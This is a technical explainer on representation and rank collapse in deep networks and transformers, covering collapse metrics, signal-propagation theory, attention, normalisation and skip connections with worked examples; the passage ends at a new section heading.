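# Representation collapse in very deep networks and what it means for interpreting intermediate features

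## Layers, representations and how collapse is measured

Representation collapse is any loss of distinctions between the internal states that a neural network computes for different inputs, or for different parts of one input. A deep network transforms its input in many steps, and states that began far apart can end up close together. This happens both in networks that fail to train and in networks that work very well. It can be a defect or an intended result of training, and occasionally it is mostly an artifact of the formula the researcher chose to measure it.

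Collapse matters for interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal states to work out what the network computes. Much of this work searches the states of one intermediate layer for meaningful structure. If the layer has merged things the researcher hoped to tell apart, the search may turn up nothing, or structure that has little to do with what the network learned.

### From layers to the residual stream

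A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the data. The vector a layer produces for an input is called the input's representation at that layer, and its entries are called activations. An image classifier with 19 layers produces 19 successive representations of each photograph, and the distance between two photographs can be measured at each layer.

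Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and carries one vector per token through all its layers. The vectors for one text form the rows of a matrix $X$.

Each transformer layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads that work side by side, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head for token $i$ as

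$$\mathrm{Attn}(X)_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W .$$

Here $x_j$ is the representation of token $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The output for each token is $W$ applied to a weighted average of that token and those before it, with more weight on tokens that match it well according to a learned score. The feedforward block then processes each token separately, so tokens mix only in attention. Repeated averaging pulls their vectors together, which can lead to rank collapse, where the tokens in a sequence converge on a single direction.

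Neither block replaces the vector it receives. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output, so that the block contributes only a change:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i+\mathrm{Attn}(X)_i,\qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i+\mathrm{FFN}(x_i).$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They called this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior, so the individual coordinates have no special status. A measure of collapse should give the same result after such a rotation, and all the measures below do.

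These sums now have many terms. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 78-layer model from November 2026. Some designs also use several residual streams in parallel. GLM-5.3-Flash has four, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, and the definitions here do too.

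The last piece is normalisation. Layer normalisation takes one token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. It can stand in two places. With $F$ for either block and LN for the normalisation,

$$\text{post-norm: } \mathrm{LN}\big(x+F(x)\big),\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x+F\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big).$$

The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm. Large models have mostly moved to pre-norm because it leaves the skip path uninterrupted, which makes deep stacks easier to train. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, argue for a return to a modified post-norm. The placement affects what a researcher measures. Post-norm brings every token's vector back to a similar length after each block. In a pre-norm model, nothing limits the length of vectors in the residual stream, and one token's vector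 may become far longer than all the others. This has little effect on the blocks, which receive a normalised copy, but a statistic computed on the raw stream can depend almost entirely on that one token.

### Two questions in one word

"Collapse" can mean that the tokens of one input converge, so that the vectors for "gold" and "dollars" in the same sentence can no longer be told apart. It can also mean that different inputs converge, so that two documents, or two photographs of dogs, end up with nearly the same representation. In an image classifier with one vector per picture, only the second kind is possible, and it includes neural collapse, in which inputs of one class converge on their class mean. Both kinds can occur in a transformer, so Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) score them separately in *Layer by Layer*. Their "prompt entropy" describes the spread of the tokens within one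 prompt. For "dataset entropy", they average the tokens of each prompt into one vector and measure how far those averages spread across prompts.

The two can move in opposite directions. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, tracked 96 long documents through transformers, layer by layer, with two numbers:

$$u=\frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C^2}},\qquad d_C=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}C^2}.$$

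$C$ is the covariance of the token vectors inside one document, and $\delta$ is the gap between that document's mean and the mean of the other documents' tokens. $d_C$ measures how many directions a document's tokens vary in, and $u$ is the size of the document's offset relative to the spread of its tokens. In untrained networks with small random weights, most documents drifted towards large $u$ and small $d_C$ with depth, so their tokens bunched up but the document stayed easy to identify. With large random weights, most drifted towards small $u$ and large $d_C$, so their tokens scattered in many directions and the differences between documents were small compared with that scatter. Eight trained models all settled in between, near $u=1.08$ and $d_C=117$. Because $u$ is a ratio, it rises when tokens bunch together even if the documents have not moved apart.

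"Collapse" can also mean either that representations become identical or that they only become close. If two inputs have exactly the same representation at some layer, for every token that later layers use, then everything computed from that layer is the same for both, and no analysis of it can tell them apart. If the representations are only close, a later weight matrix can magnify the remaining difference. Most theorems about collapse concern a limit that a network of finite depth approaches without reaching, and most experiments report closeness. Because a computer stores activations to a limited number of digits, rounding can make very close representations identical.

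"Collapse" also refers to two other problems. One is the decline of models trained on synthetic data. The other occurs in self-supervised learning, where a network can satisfy its training objective by giving all inputs nearly the same embedding.

### Six ways to put a number on it

Mean cosine similarity is the most direct measure. It averages the cosine of the angle between two rows over all pairs of the $n$ rows of $X$:

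$$\tau=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

An average of 1 means that all rows point the same way. The average doesn't depend on vector length, so two vectors in the same direction count as identical even if one is a thousand times longer. Trochelmann and colleagues use essentially this average over the tokens of a sequence to detect rank collapse.

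The rank measures are computed from the singular values of $X$, written $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$. Each singular value corresponds to a direction perpendicular to the others, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the total squared length of the rows along direction $k$. That direction's share of the total squared length across all directions is $p_k=\sigma_k^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$.

The numerical rank is the number of directions above some threshold. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, count the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed one thousandth of the largest. Since those values correspond to squares, a direction counts once its $\sigma_k$ is more than about 3 per cent of $\sigma_1$. The other three rank measures have no cut-off:

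$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}=\frac{1}{p_1},\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^4}=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2},$$

$$\text{matrix entropy: } H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

The exponential of $H$ is also a count of directions, and "effective rank" usually means this number. If $K$ directions carry equal shares and the rest carry nothing, all three counts equal $K$.

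They are in fact close relatives. Skean and colleagues define matrix entropy for any order $\alpha>0$ as

$$S_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_k p_k^\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes $H$. At $\alpha=2$ its exponential is the participation ratio, as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the stable rank, and as $\alpha$ goes to 0 it becomes the ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero direction equally. Because $S_\alpha$ never increases with $\alpha$, the order is fixed for every matrix:

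$$\text{stable rank}\le\text{participation ratio}\le e^{H}\le\text{rank}.$$

The choice among them is a choice of how much weight small directions deserve.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) answers another kind of question, namely how similar two layers are to each other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, take the representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same inputs at two layers, subtract the mean of each column, and compute

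$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if pairs of inputs that are similar at one layer are similar at the other. Rotating a layer or rescaling it as a whole leaves the score alone, whereas stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it so: they proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of inputs.

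A high CKA between neighbouring layers indicates that the later one has kept the arrangement of the inputs, but does not show whether that arrangement has collapsed. CKA also depends heavily on the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose the centred representations at two layers both have singular values 10, 1, 1, 1, and the inputs vary identically along the largest direction but in unrelated ways along the three small ones. The CKA between the layers is still $10000/10003$, or 0.9997.

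### One matrix, four verdicts

A small example brings out how far the formulas can disagree. Take four tokens with the representations

$$(5,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12),\quad (5,\ \tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12),\quad (5,\ -\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12),\quad (5,\ -\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12).$$

The singular values of this matrix are 10, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 103, so the stable rank is $103/100$ and the participation ratio is $103^2/10003$. The table gives each measure before and after subtracting the mean of the four tokens.

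| Measure | As it stands | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.96 | −0.33 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 3 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 1.18 | 3 |
| Numerical rank | 4 | 3 |

The four tokens have collapsed onto a line according to the stable rank, but the matrix has full numerical rank. Both results are correct because one direction dominates while the tokens still differ from one another in three further directions. The numerical rank also changes the most abruptly of these measures. If the three small singular values were 0.3 instead of 1, it would drop from 4 to 1 under the threshold of Masarczyk and colleagues, while the stable rank would barely change.

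The right-hand column may be the more instructive. In this example, the dominant direction is exactly what the four tokens have in common, so subtracting the mean removes it. Published studies differ on whether to subtract the mean. Song and colleagues discard the first few tokens and any others with exceptionally long vectors, then centre within each document. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also computes its ranks on centred embeddings, and reports that the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum. Skean and colleagues define entropy on the uncentred matrix, as do Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). Their compression valley, a dip in entropy in the middle layers of language models, is therefore a finding about raw vectors, in which a few very large activations can outweigh everything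 else.

Metrics with the same name can also be computed differently. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, compute effective rank from the singular values without squaring them, which gives 2.21 for the example rather than 1.18. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies the stable-rank formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which in effect squares the singular values twice and gives 1.0003 for the uncentred example. Such differences can change how a study classifies a network. Gowda and Mittal classify a training run as destructive collapse only if it ends with a stable rank of at most 1.05 and an effective rank of at most 1.5. A run that ended at the example matrix would not count as destructive collapse under their formula, but would under the squared one.

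Rank measures also cannot exceed the number of rows, so a 20-token sentence yields a rank of at most 20 regardless of the model. Comparisons between layers therefore need to use the same inputs.

### Tools for reading a layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's representations to predict some property of the input, such as the class of an image or the grammatical role of a word. High accuracy means that a flat boundary in the space of activations separates the property's values. This evidence is correlational, because the network may not use the information the probe detects.

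A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each representation $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary that is usually much larger than the width of the layer. It computes $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b)$, where ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and then the reconstruction $\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+c$. Training minimises the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, for instance with a penalty on their sum. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each direction and try to name it.

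With either tool, the choice of layer can change the answer. Skean and colleagues took text embeddings from every layer of several language models and tested them on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by up to 16 per cent on average. A layer that looks easy to interpret may also be a poor one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared training runs of a model with 768-dimensional representations. Averaged over the first five layers, the participation ratio was 98 to 107 in runs that converged properly and 30 to 46 in failed runs. In two of the failed runs, it fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at a single layer. Yet every failed run scored higher on the paper's measure of legibility (41 to 49 per cent) than every good run (34 to 38 per cent). A collapsed representation varies less, so it is easier to predict.

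That is one reason for using a random baseline, which means running the same analysis on a network, or with an analysis tool, that has random weights. If a result also appears in the baseline, training isn't needed to explain it. But the baseline has to be fair. Song and colleagues compared their eight trained models with 156 untrained runs, varying the scale of the random weights from 0.005 to 1. A single scale would have shown only one of the two directions in which untrained networks drift.

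Here, feature learning means a change in a layer's representation that training caused and that the network's output depends on. A representation can change without affecting the output, and a layer can look structured because of its architecture or starting weights alone. In degenerate convergence, by contrast, representations grow alike because of architecture, initialisation or failed training, and the similarity doesn't help with any task. The size of a change is a poor guide to which of the two has occurred. Masarczyk and colleagues found that training an image classifier changed the weights of the later layers much less than those of the early ones, and that the later layers added little to the accuracy of a linear probe. But the network's performance fell sharply when they reset the later layers to their initial weights.

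## Why depth makes inputs more alike in untrained networks

Degenerate convergence is easiest to study in an untrained network, where the weights are random and similarity between representations cannot come from learning. If the layers are wide, the similarity of two inputs after a layer is a fixed function of their similarity before it. Applying that function once per layer gives their similarity at any depth.

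### Two inputs in a fully connected network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out this function for fully connected networks. They drew each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width of the previous layer. Each unit also had a bias, a random constant with variance $\sigma_b^2$. A unit then receives a sum of many independent terms, so across a wide layer these sums are close to Gaussian. Two numbers are enough to follow a pair of inputs: the mean square $q$ of the sums, and the cosine $c$ between the two vectors of sums. In networks that used the tanh function, $q$ often settled within four layers at a value $q^*$ that was the same for every input. From then on only the cosine changes, according to the correlation map

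$$c_{l+1}=\frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(u_1)\,\phi(u_2)\big]+\sigma_b^2\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and $u_1,u_2$ are Gaussian variables with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c_l$.

Identical inputs stay identical, so $c=1$ is always a fixed point. Whether nearly identical inputs merge or separate depends on the slope of the map at that point,

$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

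with $z$ a standard Gaussian variable. The slope is also the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference. When $\chi_1<1$ the network is in the ordered phase, and all pairs of inputs converge towards $c=1$. When $\chi_1>1$ it is in the chaotic phase, where small differences grow and pairs settle at some lower cosine $c^*$. The boundary between the phases is the edge of chaos.

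In the chaotic phase, too, near-duplicate pairs and unrelated pairs converge to the same cosine $c^*$, so at great depth the cosine no longer reflects how similar two inputs were.

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how quickly this happens. The gap $|c_l-c^*|$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-l/\xi_c}$, and in the ordered phase the depth scale is $\xi_c=-1/\ln\chi_1$. A slope $\chi_1$ of 0.9 gives a scale of 9.5 layers, and a slope of 0.99 gives about 100. At the edge of chaos the scale is infinite. The slope also affects the gradients, the signals that training sends backwards through the network. Each layer multiplies their mean square by $\chi_1$, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about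 $6\xi_c$, though they could not explain the factor of six. At that depth, only $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%, of the original gap is left.

Their framework assumes a bounded function such as tanh and does not cover ReLU, for which $q$ may grow without limit. With $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, however, $q$ stays constant, and the map has a closed form that Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, take from earlier work by Cho and Saul:

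$$c'=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi}.$$

Two inputs at right angles have cosine $c=0$. After one layer their cosine is $1/\pi=0.32$, and the next four layers bring it to 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74. It reaches 0.87 after ten layers and about 0.996 after a hundred, when the angle is about 5 degrees. The cosine rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two output vectors share a positive mean. The function that maps one layer's cosine to the next has a slope of exactly 1 at $c=1$, which puts the network at the edge of chaos. The inputs still converge, but slowly, with $1-c$ falling roughly as $1/l^2$ after $l$ layers rather than exponentially.

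Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, show a similar effect. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) passed handwritten digits through an untrained 20-layer network and tried to classify them from each layer. Their classifier averaged the labels of the training images, weighting each by its inner product with the test image. It could not use the representations beyond the sixth layer. They note that information may survive in a form that such a simple classifier cannot detect. After training on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer network of this kind could reproduce its input images fairly well, so depth alone did not make the task impossible.

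### Attention without skip connections

In a transformer, attention makes the tokens of one input alike much faster than random fully connected layers make different inputs alike. Attention compares tokens using two learned projections, the query $x_iW_Q$ and the key $x_jW_K$. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is their inner product divided by $\sqrt{d_{qk}}$, where $d_{qk}$ is their width. The softmax function exponentiates token $i$'s scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give the weights $a_{ij}$. Attention then averages the tokens using these weights and multiplies the average by the value matrix $W$.

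Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed networks of attention layers alone, without skip connections or feedforward blocks. From every row of $X$ they subtracted the single vector that fits all rows best, and they called what was left the residual. If the residual is zero, all tokens are identical. Writing $r_0$ for its size at the input and $r_L$ for its size after $L$ layers, they proved that

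$$r_L\le C^{(3^L-1)/2}\,r_0^{\,3^L},\qquad C=\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $\beta$ is an upper bound on the size of the weights. The size of a matrix here is the geometric mean of its largest row sum and its largest column sum, both in absolute values. Multiplying both sides by $\sqrt C$ gives a more readable form:

$$\sqrt C\,r_L\le\big(\sqrt C\,r_0\big)^{3^L}.$$

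If $\sqrt C\,r_0$ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.06 after three layers and less than $10^{-11}$ after five. This decay is called "doubly exponential" because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

The 3 comes from the way attention weights depend on the tokens. Write each token as $x_i=x+R_i$, a shared part plus a residual, and let $M=W_QW_K^{\top}$. Apart from the constant $1/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$, the score of token $j$ for token $i$ is

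$$xMx^{\top}+R_iMx^{\top}+xMR_j^{\top}+R_iMR_j^{\top}.$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The third is the same for every $i$, so it affects every token's weights in the same way. Only the last term makes one token's weights differ from another's, and it is second order in the residual. These differences in weights multiply values that differ only to first order, so the outputs differ to third order. As the tokens become more alike, so do their attention weights, and the next layer shrinks the tokens' differences by a larger factor. If the attention weights were fixed, that factor would be constant.

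The bound is uninformative when $\sqrt C\,r_0$ exceeds 1, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside the region it covers. They removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and passed 32 excerpts of 128 tokens through them. The residual fell rapidly in all three, with both random and trained weights.

If a feedforward block can stretch differences by at most a factor $\lambda$, then $C$ becomes $C\lambda$ in the bound, but the exponent $3^L$ does not change. Without skip connections, the output is a sum over $H^L$ paths, each of which passes through one head in every layer. Skip connections let a path bypass any layer, so there are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths of length $l$. The path of length zero carries the input to the output unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that, with skip connections, the residual does not shrink at all for infinitely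 many choices of weights. Their simplest example switches attention off by setting all value matrices to zero, so the proof shows only that collapse can be avoided. They left a tight lower bound for realistic weights as an open problem.

### The mask as a graph

Graph neural networks had the same problem before transformers did. They store one vector per node of a graph, and each layer mixes that vector with those of neighbouring nodes. With enough layers the vectors converge, which is called over-smoothing. A transformer whose tokens can all attend to each other corresponds to a graph in which every pair of nodes is connected, and Lee (2025), *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the two cases in detail. Over-smoothing is often measured on graphs by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbouring nodes divided by the number of nodes, which falls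 to zero as neighbours become identical. Later work disproved some researchers' hope that learned attention weights would prevent over-smoothing. Sharper weights slow the mixing, but softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, so some mixing always takes place. Because of over-smoothing, graph networks rarely have more than six layers.

The proof by Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other, so it does not cover the causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones in most language models. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, closed the gap by treating the mask as a directed graph. Suppose there is a token whose content can reach all the others, directly or through several layers. With bounded weights, and still without skip connections or normalisation, they proved that the total distance $\mu$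 of the tokens from their mean obeys

$$\mu(X^{(t)})\le K\,(1-\epsilon^{r})^{t/r}$$

after $t$ layers. $K$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the permitted attention weights, and $r$ is the number of layers that the central token's content needs to reach the most distant token. Under the usual causal mask, the first token plays this part and $r=1$. It attends only to itself, and every later token mixes in some of it at each layer.

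For local masks, the theorem guarantees little collapse at practical depths. If each of 128 tokens can attend only to itself and its immediate predecessor, $r$ is 127 and $\epsilon$ is at most one half, so the bound barely decreases from one layer to the next. In attention-only networks, Wu and colleagues observed exponential collapse under all four masks they tried, though it was slower with the local masks.

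### What layer normalisation can prevent

Dong and colleagues also argued that layer normalisation plays no role, since rescaling tokens cannot raise the rank of their matrix. That is true of any single layer, but collapse is a limit over many layers, and rescaling can change the limit. Wu and colleagues gave an example with two tokens in two dimensions. The first token is $(0,1)$ and attends only to itself. The second gives equal weight to both tokens, and the value matrix is

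$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token never changes. Let the second be $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The average of the two is $(-0.25,\,0.07)$, and multiplying it by $W$ gives $(-0.25,\,-0.43)$. This is the second token at half its length, and normalisation restores its full length, so the two tokens stay apart at every depth. Without the rescaling, the shortened token would contribute less to the next average, and the first token would gradually dominate.

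Wu and colleagues extended this to longer sequences, showing that for suitable weights, causal attention with normalisation has stable arrangements of every rank from one to full. They also proved that when the value matrices are orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect vectors, all tokens converge exponentially to one point under mild conditions on the inputs and the mask. Normalisation can therefore prevent collapse, but does not do so for all weights.

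In experiments with randomly initialised BERT-style networks, adding normalisation to pure attention was enough to keep $\mu$ well above zero, even at 128 layers. Because $\mu$ is a total distance, this result rules out complete collapse but is compatible with an average cosine close to 1.

### Ten tokens and a skip connection

All of these theorems leave out the skip connection. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated its effect assuming that each token attends equally to all $n$ tokens, which is nearly true at the usual starting weights. A simple example of their formulas starts with ten tokens of length 1 at right angles to one another. Each layer has a new random value matrix $W$, scaled to preserve lengths on average. Without a skip connection, one layer turns every token into $\bar xW$, where $\bar x$ is the mean token, so all cosines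 between tokens are 1.

With a skip connection, and a factor $\alpha$ on the attention branch, the update is

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\,\bar xW .$$

Let $s$ be the expected squared length of a token, $p$ the expected inner product of two different tokens, and $m$ the expected squared length of the mean token. The cross terms average to zero because $W$ is random, which leaves

$$s\leftarrow s+\alpha^2m,\qquad p\leftarrow p+\alpha^2m,\qquad m\leftarrow(1+\alpha^2)\,m .$$

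At the start $s=1$, $p=0$ and $m=1/n$. Since $s$ and $p$ grow by the same amount, $s-p$ remains 1. The mean's squared length is $m=\big(s+(n-1)p\big)/n=p+1/n$, so after $L$ layers

$$\frac ps=\frac{m-\frac1n}{m+1-\frac1n}=\frac{(1+\alpha^2)^L-1}{(1+\alpha^2)^L+n-1}.$$

For $n=10$ and $\alpha=1$ this is $(2^L-1)/(2^L+9)$, which gives $31/41=0.76$ after 5 layers and $1023/1033=0.99$ after 10. A skip connection of ordinary strength therefore delays the alignment of the tokens by only a few layers. Longer sequences delay it a little more because the mean of many orthogonal tokens has a small norm. With a thousand tokens, it takes 17 layers to reach 0.99.

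If $\alpha^2=1/L$ instead, the power becomes $(1+1/L)^L$, which never exceeds $e$. The cosine then stays below

$$\frac{e-1}{e+9}=0.147$$

however deep the network is. This is the remedy that Noci and colleagues propose, namely to scale each branch by $1/\sqrt L$. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) recommends the same kind of scaling.

Pre-norm has a similar but milder effect. The stream grows but the input to the attention branch does not, so each layer adds less relative to the stream. The update becomes $s\leftarrow s+m/s$, and $p$ and $m$ also grow by $m/s$. Post-norm rescales all tokens equally here, so it does not change their cosines.

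| Layers | No skip | Skip, $\alpha=1$ | Same with pre-norm | Skip, $\alpha=1/\sqrt L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

As in the earlier example of four tokens, the high cosine comes from what the tokens share and does not mean that their differences are gone. Every token receives the same addition, $\alpha\bar xW$, so the difference $x_i-x_j$ between two tokens never changes. After ten layers with $\alpha=1$, the tokens' length has grown from 1 to about 10, but the distance between them is the same. Post-norm rescaling, however, shrinks the distance between two tokens from 1.41 to 0.14.

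A low cosine can also be misleading. *Transformers Get Stable* reports that dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, keeps the similarity of tokens below 1 in deep untrained transformers. But Schoenholz and colleagues had shown for fully connected networks that dropout makes even identical inputs drift apart, since each receives its own random pattern of zeros. At least some of the difference that dropout maintains is therefore noise. Dropout also removes the edge of chaos, and when Schoenholz and colleagues dropped just 1 per cent of activations, they could train networks only up to about 100 layers deep.

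### Why collapsed tokens stop attention from learning

Alignment at initialization matters for training because queries and keys only determine the weights of an average. If every token has the same vector $v$, the average is $v$ whatever the weights, so no small change to $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can alter the output, and their gradients are zero. Noci and colleagues proved this for uniform attention.

Noci and colleagues also derived how the gradients change as tokens become more alike. For Gaussian tokens of fixed length whose pairwise cosine is $\rho$, the expected squared gradient of attention's output is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$ for the query matrix and to $1+(n-1)\rho$ for the value matrix, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With ten tokens at a cosine of 0.99, the expected squared gradient is a ten-thousandth of its value at $\rho=0$ for the query matrix and about ten times its value at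 $\rho=0$ for the value matrix. The value matrices in the later layers can then learn from the first training step, while the attention patterns hardly change. Their deeper translation models had more trouble escaping from this state.

### When attention is too sharp

If uniform attention is what merges the tokens, larger query and key weights look like an obvious cure, since they make attention more selective. Giorlandino and Goldt showed that this leads to a different failure. They gave the scores a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\ln n}$ and let the number of tokens $n$ go to infinity. The softmax then behaves like a model from statistical physics, the random energy model, which has a sharp phase transition. For normalised tokens with average cosine $\rho$, it occurs at

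$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}} .$$

When $\beta$ is below $\beta_c$, attention is spread over so many tokens that the output is their mean, and one layer without a skip connection brings the cosine between tokens to 1. When $\beta$ is above $\beta_c$, the few largest scores dominate the sum, and the squared attention weights add up to $1-\beta_c/\beta$ instead of zero. Each token then draws on the few others that the random weights favour. This is called entropy collapse because the attention weights have low entropy. It keeps tokens distinct but makes training unstable, and skip connections do not fix it.

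Sharp attention does not fully protect against rank collapse either. Above the transition, one layer changes the average cosine to

$$\rho'=\frac{\rho}{1-\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\,/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=3$ and no skip connections, a cosine similarity of 0.5 between tokens rises to 0.75 after the first layer and 0.98 after the second. By then $\beta_c$ has risen to about 10, so $\beta$ is below the transition and the third layer merges the tokens completely.

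In sequences of finite length, the transition is gradual and begins at around $\beta_c/2$. Sequence length also affects rank collapse, which *Mind the Gap* (2024) traces to the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of a random attention matrix. The largest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which all tokens are equal. According to Giorlandino and Goldt, at standard initial weights the other eigenvalues shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sequence length, so without a skip connection a long text can lose most of the differences between its tokens in one layer.

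Giorlandino and Goldt combined their result with the ReLU map and formulas for normalisation and skip connections to compute a trainability diagram for a 60-layer post-norm BERT. Its axes are $\beta$ and the strength of the skip connection around attention, which they define as a multiplier on the skip path rather than the branch. They tested the diagram by training models on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. At $\beta\approx0.02$, the value a standard software library produces for this model, the diagram places a skip strength of 1 in the region of rank collapse and strengths of 1.5 and 2 in the trainable region. The model with a skip strength of 1 failed to train, and the other two trained successfully.

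The algebra of the ten tokens roughly explains why. The value matrices in this test had a variance parameter of 0.2, so each attention layer multiplies the shared part of the tokens, relative to their differences, by $1+0.2/(\text{skip strength})^2$. Over 60 layers, this multiplies to about 56,000 at skip strength 1 and 19 at skip strength 2, not counting the effect of the ReLU blocks.

The entropy-collapse runs, at $\beta=1.8$, failed at all three skip strengths. These runs used 12 layers to rule out rank collapse as the cause. The results agree well with the theory, but they come from only a handful of runs, and the boundary may also depend on the optimiser. In a one-layer model, a lower learning rate partly relieved entropy collapse.

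They also tried subtracting the mean from attention's output, which removes the shared part directly. With this change, a 30-layer model could be trained in a setting where the ordinary version failed. *Mind the Gap* proposes a similar remedy.

### Where real models depart from the theory

No large language model in common use is built from attention layers alone, and the other components counteract the tendency to collapse at a doubly exponential rate. Giorlandino and Goldt describe a whole sequence by one average length and one average cosine, which works only if all tokens are in a similar situation. Under a causal mask they are not, because early tokens average over very few others. In a 50-layer causal model with sequences of about 200 tokens, the predictions failed for the first 50 tokens and held for the last 50, so rank collapse in such a model mainly affects the later tokens.

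The calculations also assume that tokens start at right angles to one another, but repeated words in real sentences start from the same embedding. Noci and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the feedforward blocks with a linear function. A linear block multiplies squared lengths and inner products by the same factor, so the cosines between tokens don't change, while a real ReLU block raises them further.

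The most important assumption is that all weights are independent random numbers, which stops being true as soon as training begins. Models that start far below $\beta_c$ do train, even though Giorlandino and Goldt's results seem to leave no starting point from which attention could learn. Below $\beta_c$, the query and key gradients vanish in very long sequences even when the tokens are all different, and above it, entropy collapse sets in. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that the embeddings still receive a gradient through the skip connections. The first update gives the tokens a structure that independent random vectors lack, so the formula for the vanishing gradient no longer applies.

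## Rank collapse during the training of transformers

Training can separate tokens that started out aligned, and it can also align tokens that started out distinct.

### A collapse that training causes and then undoes

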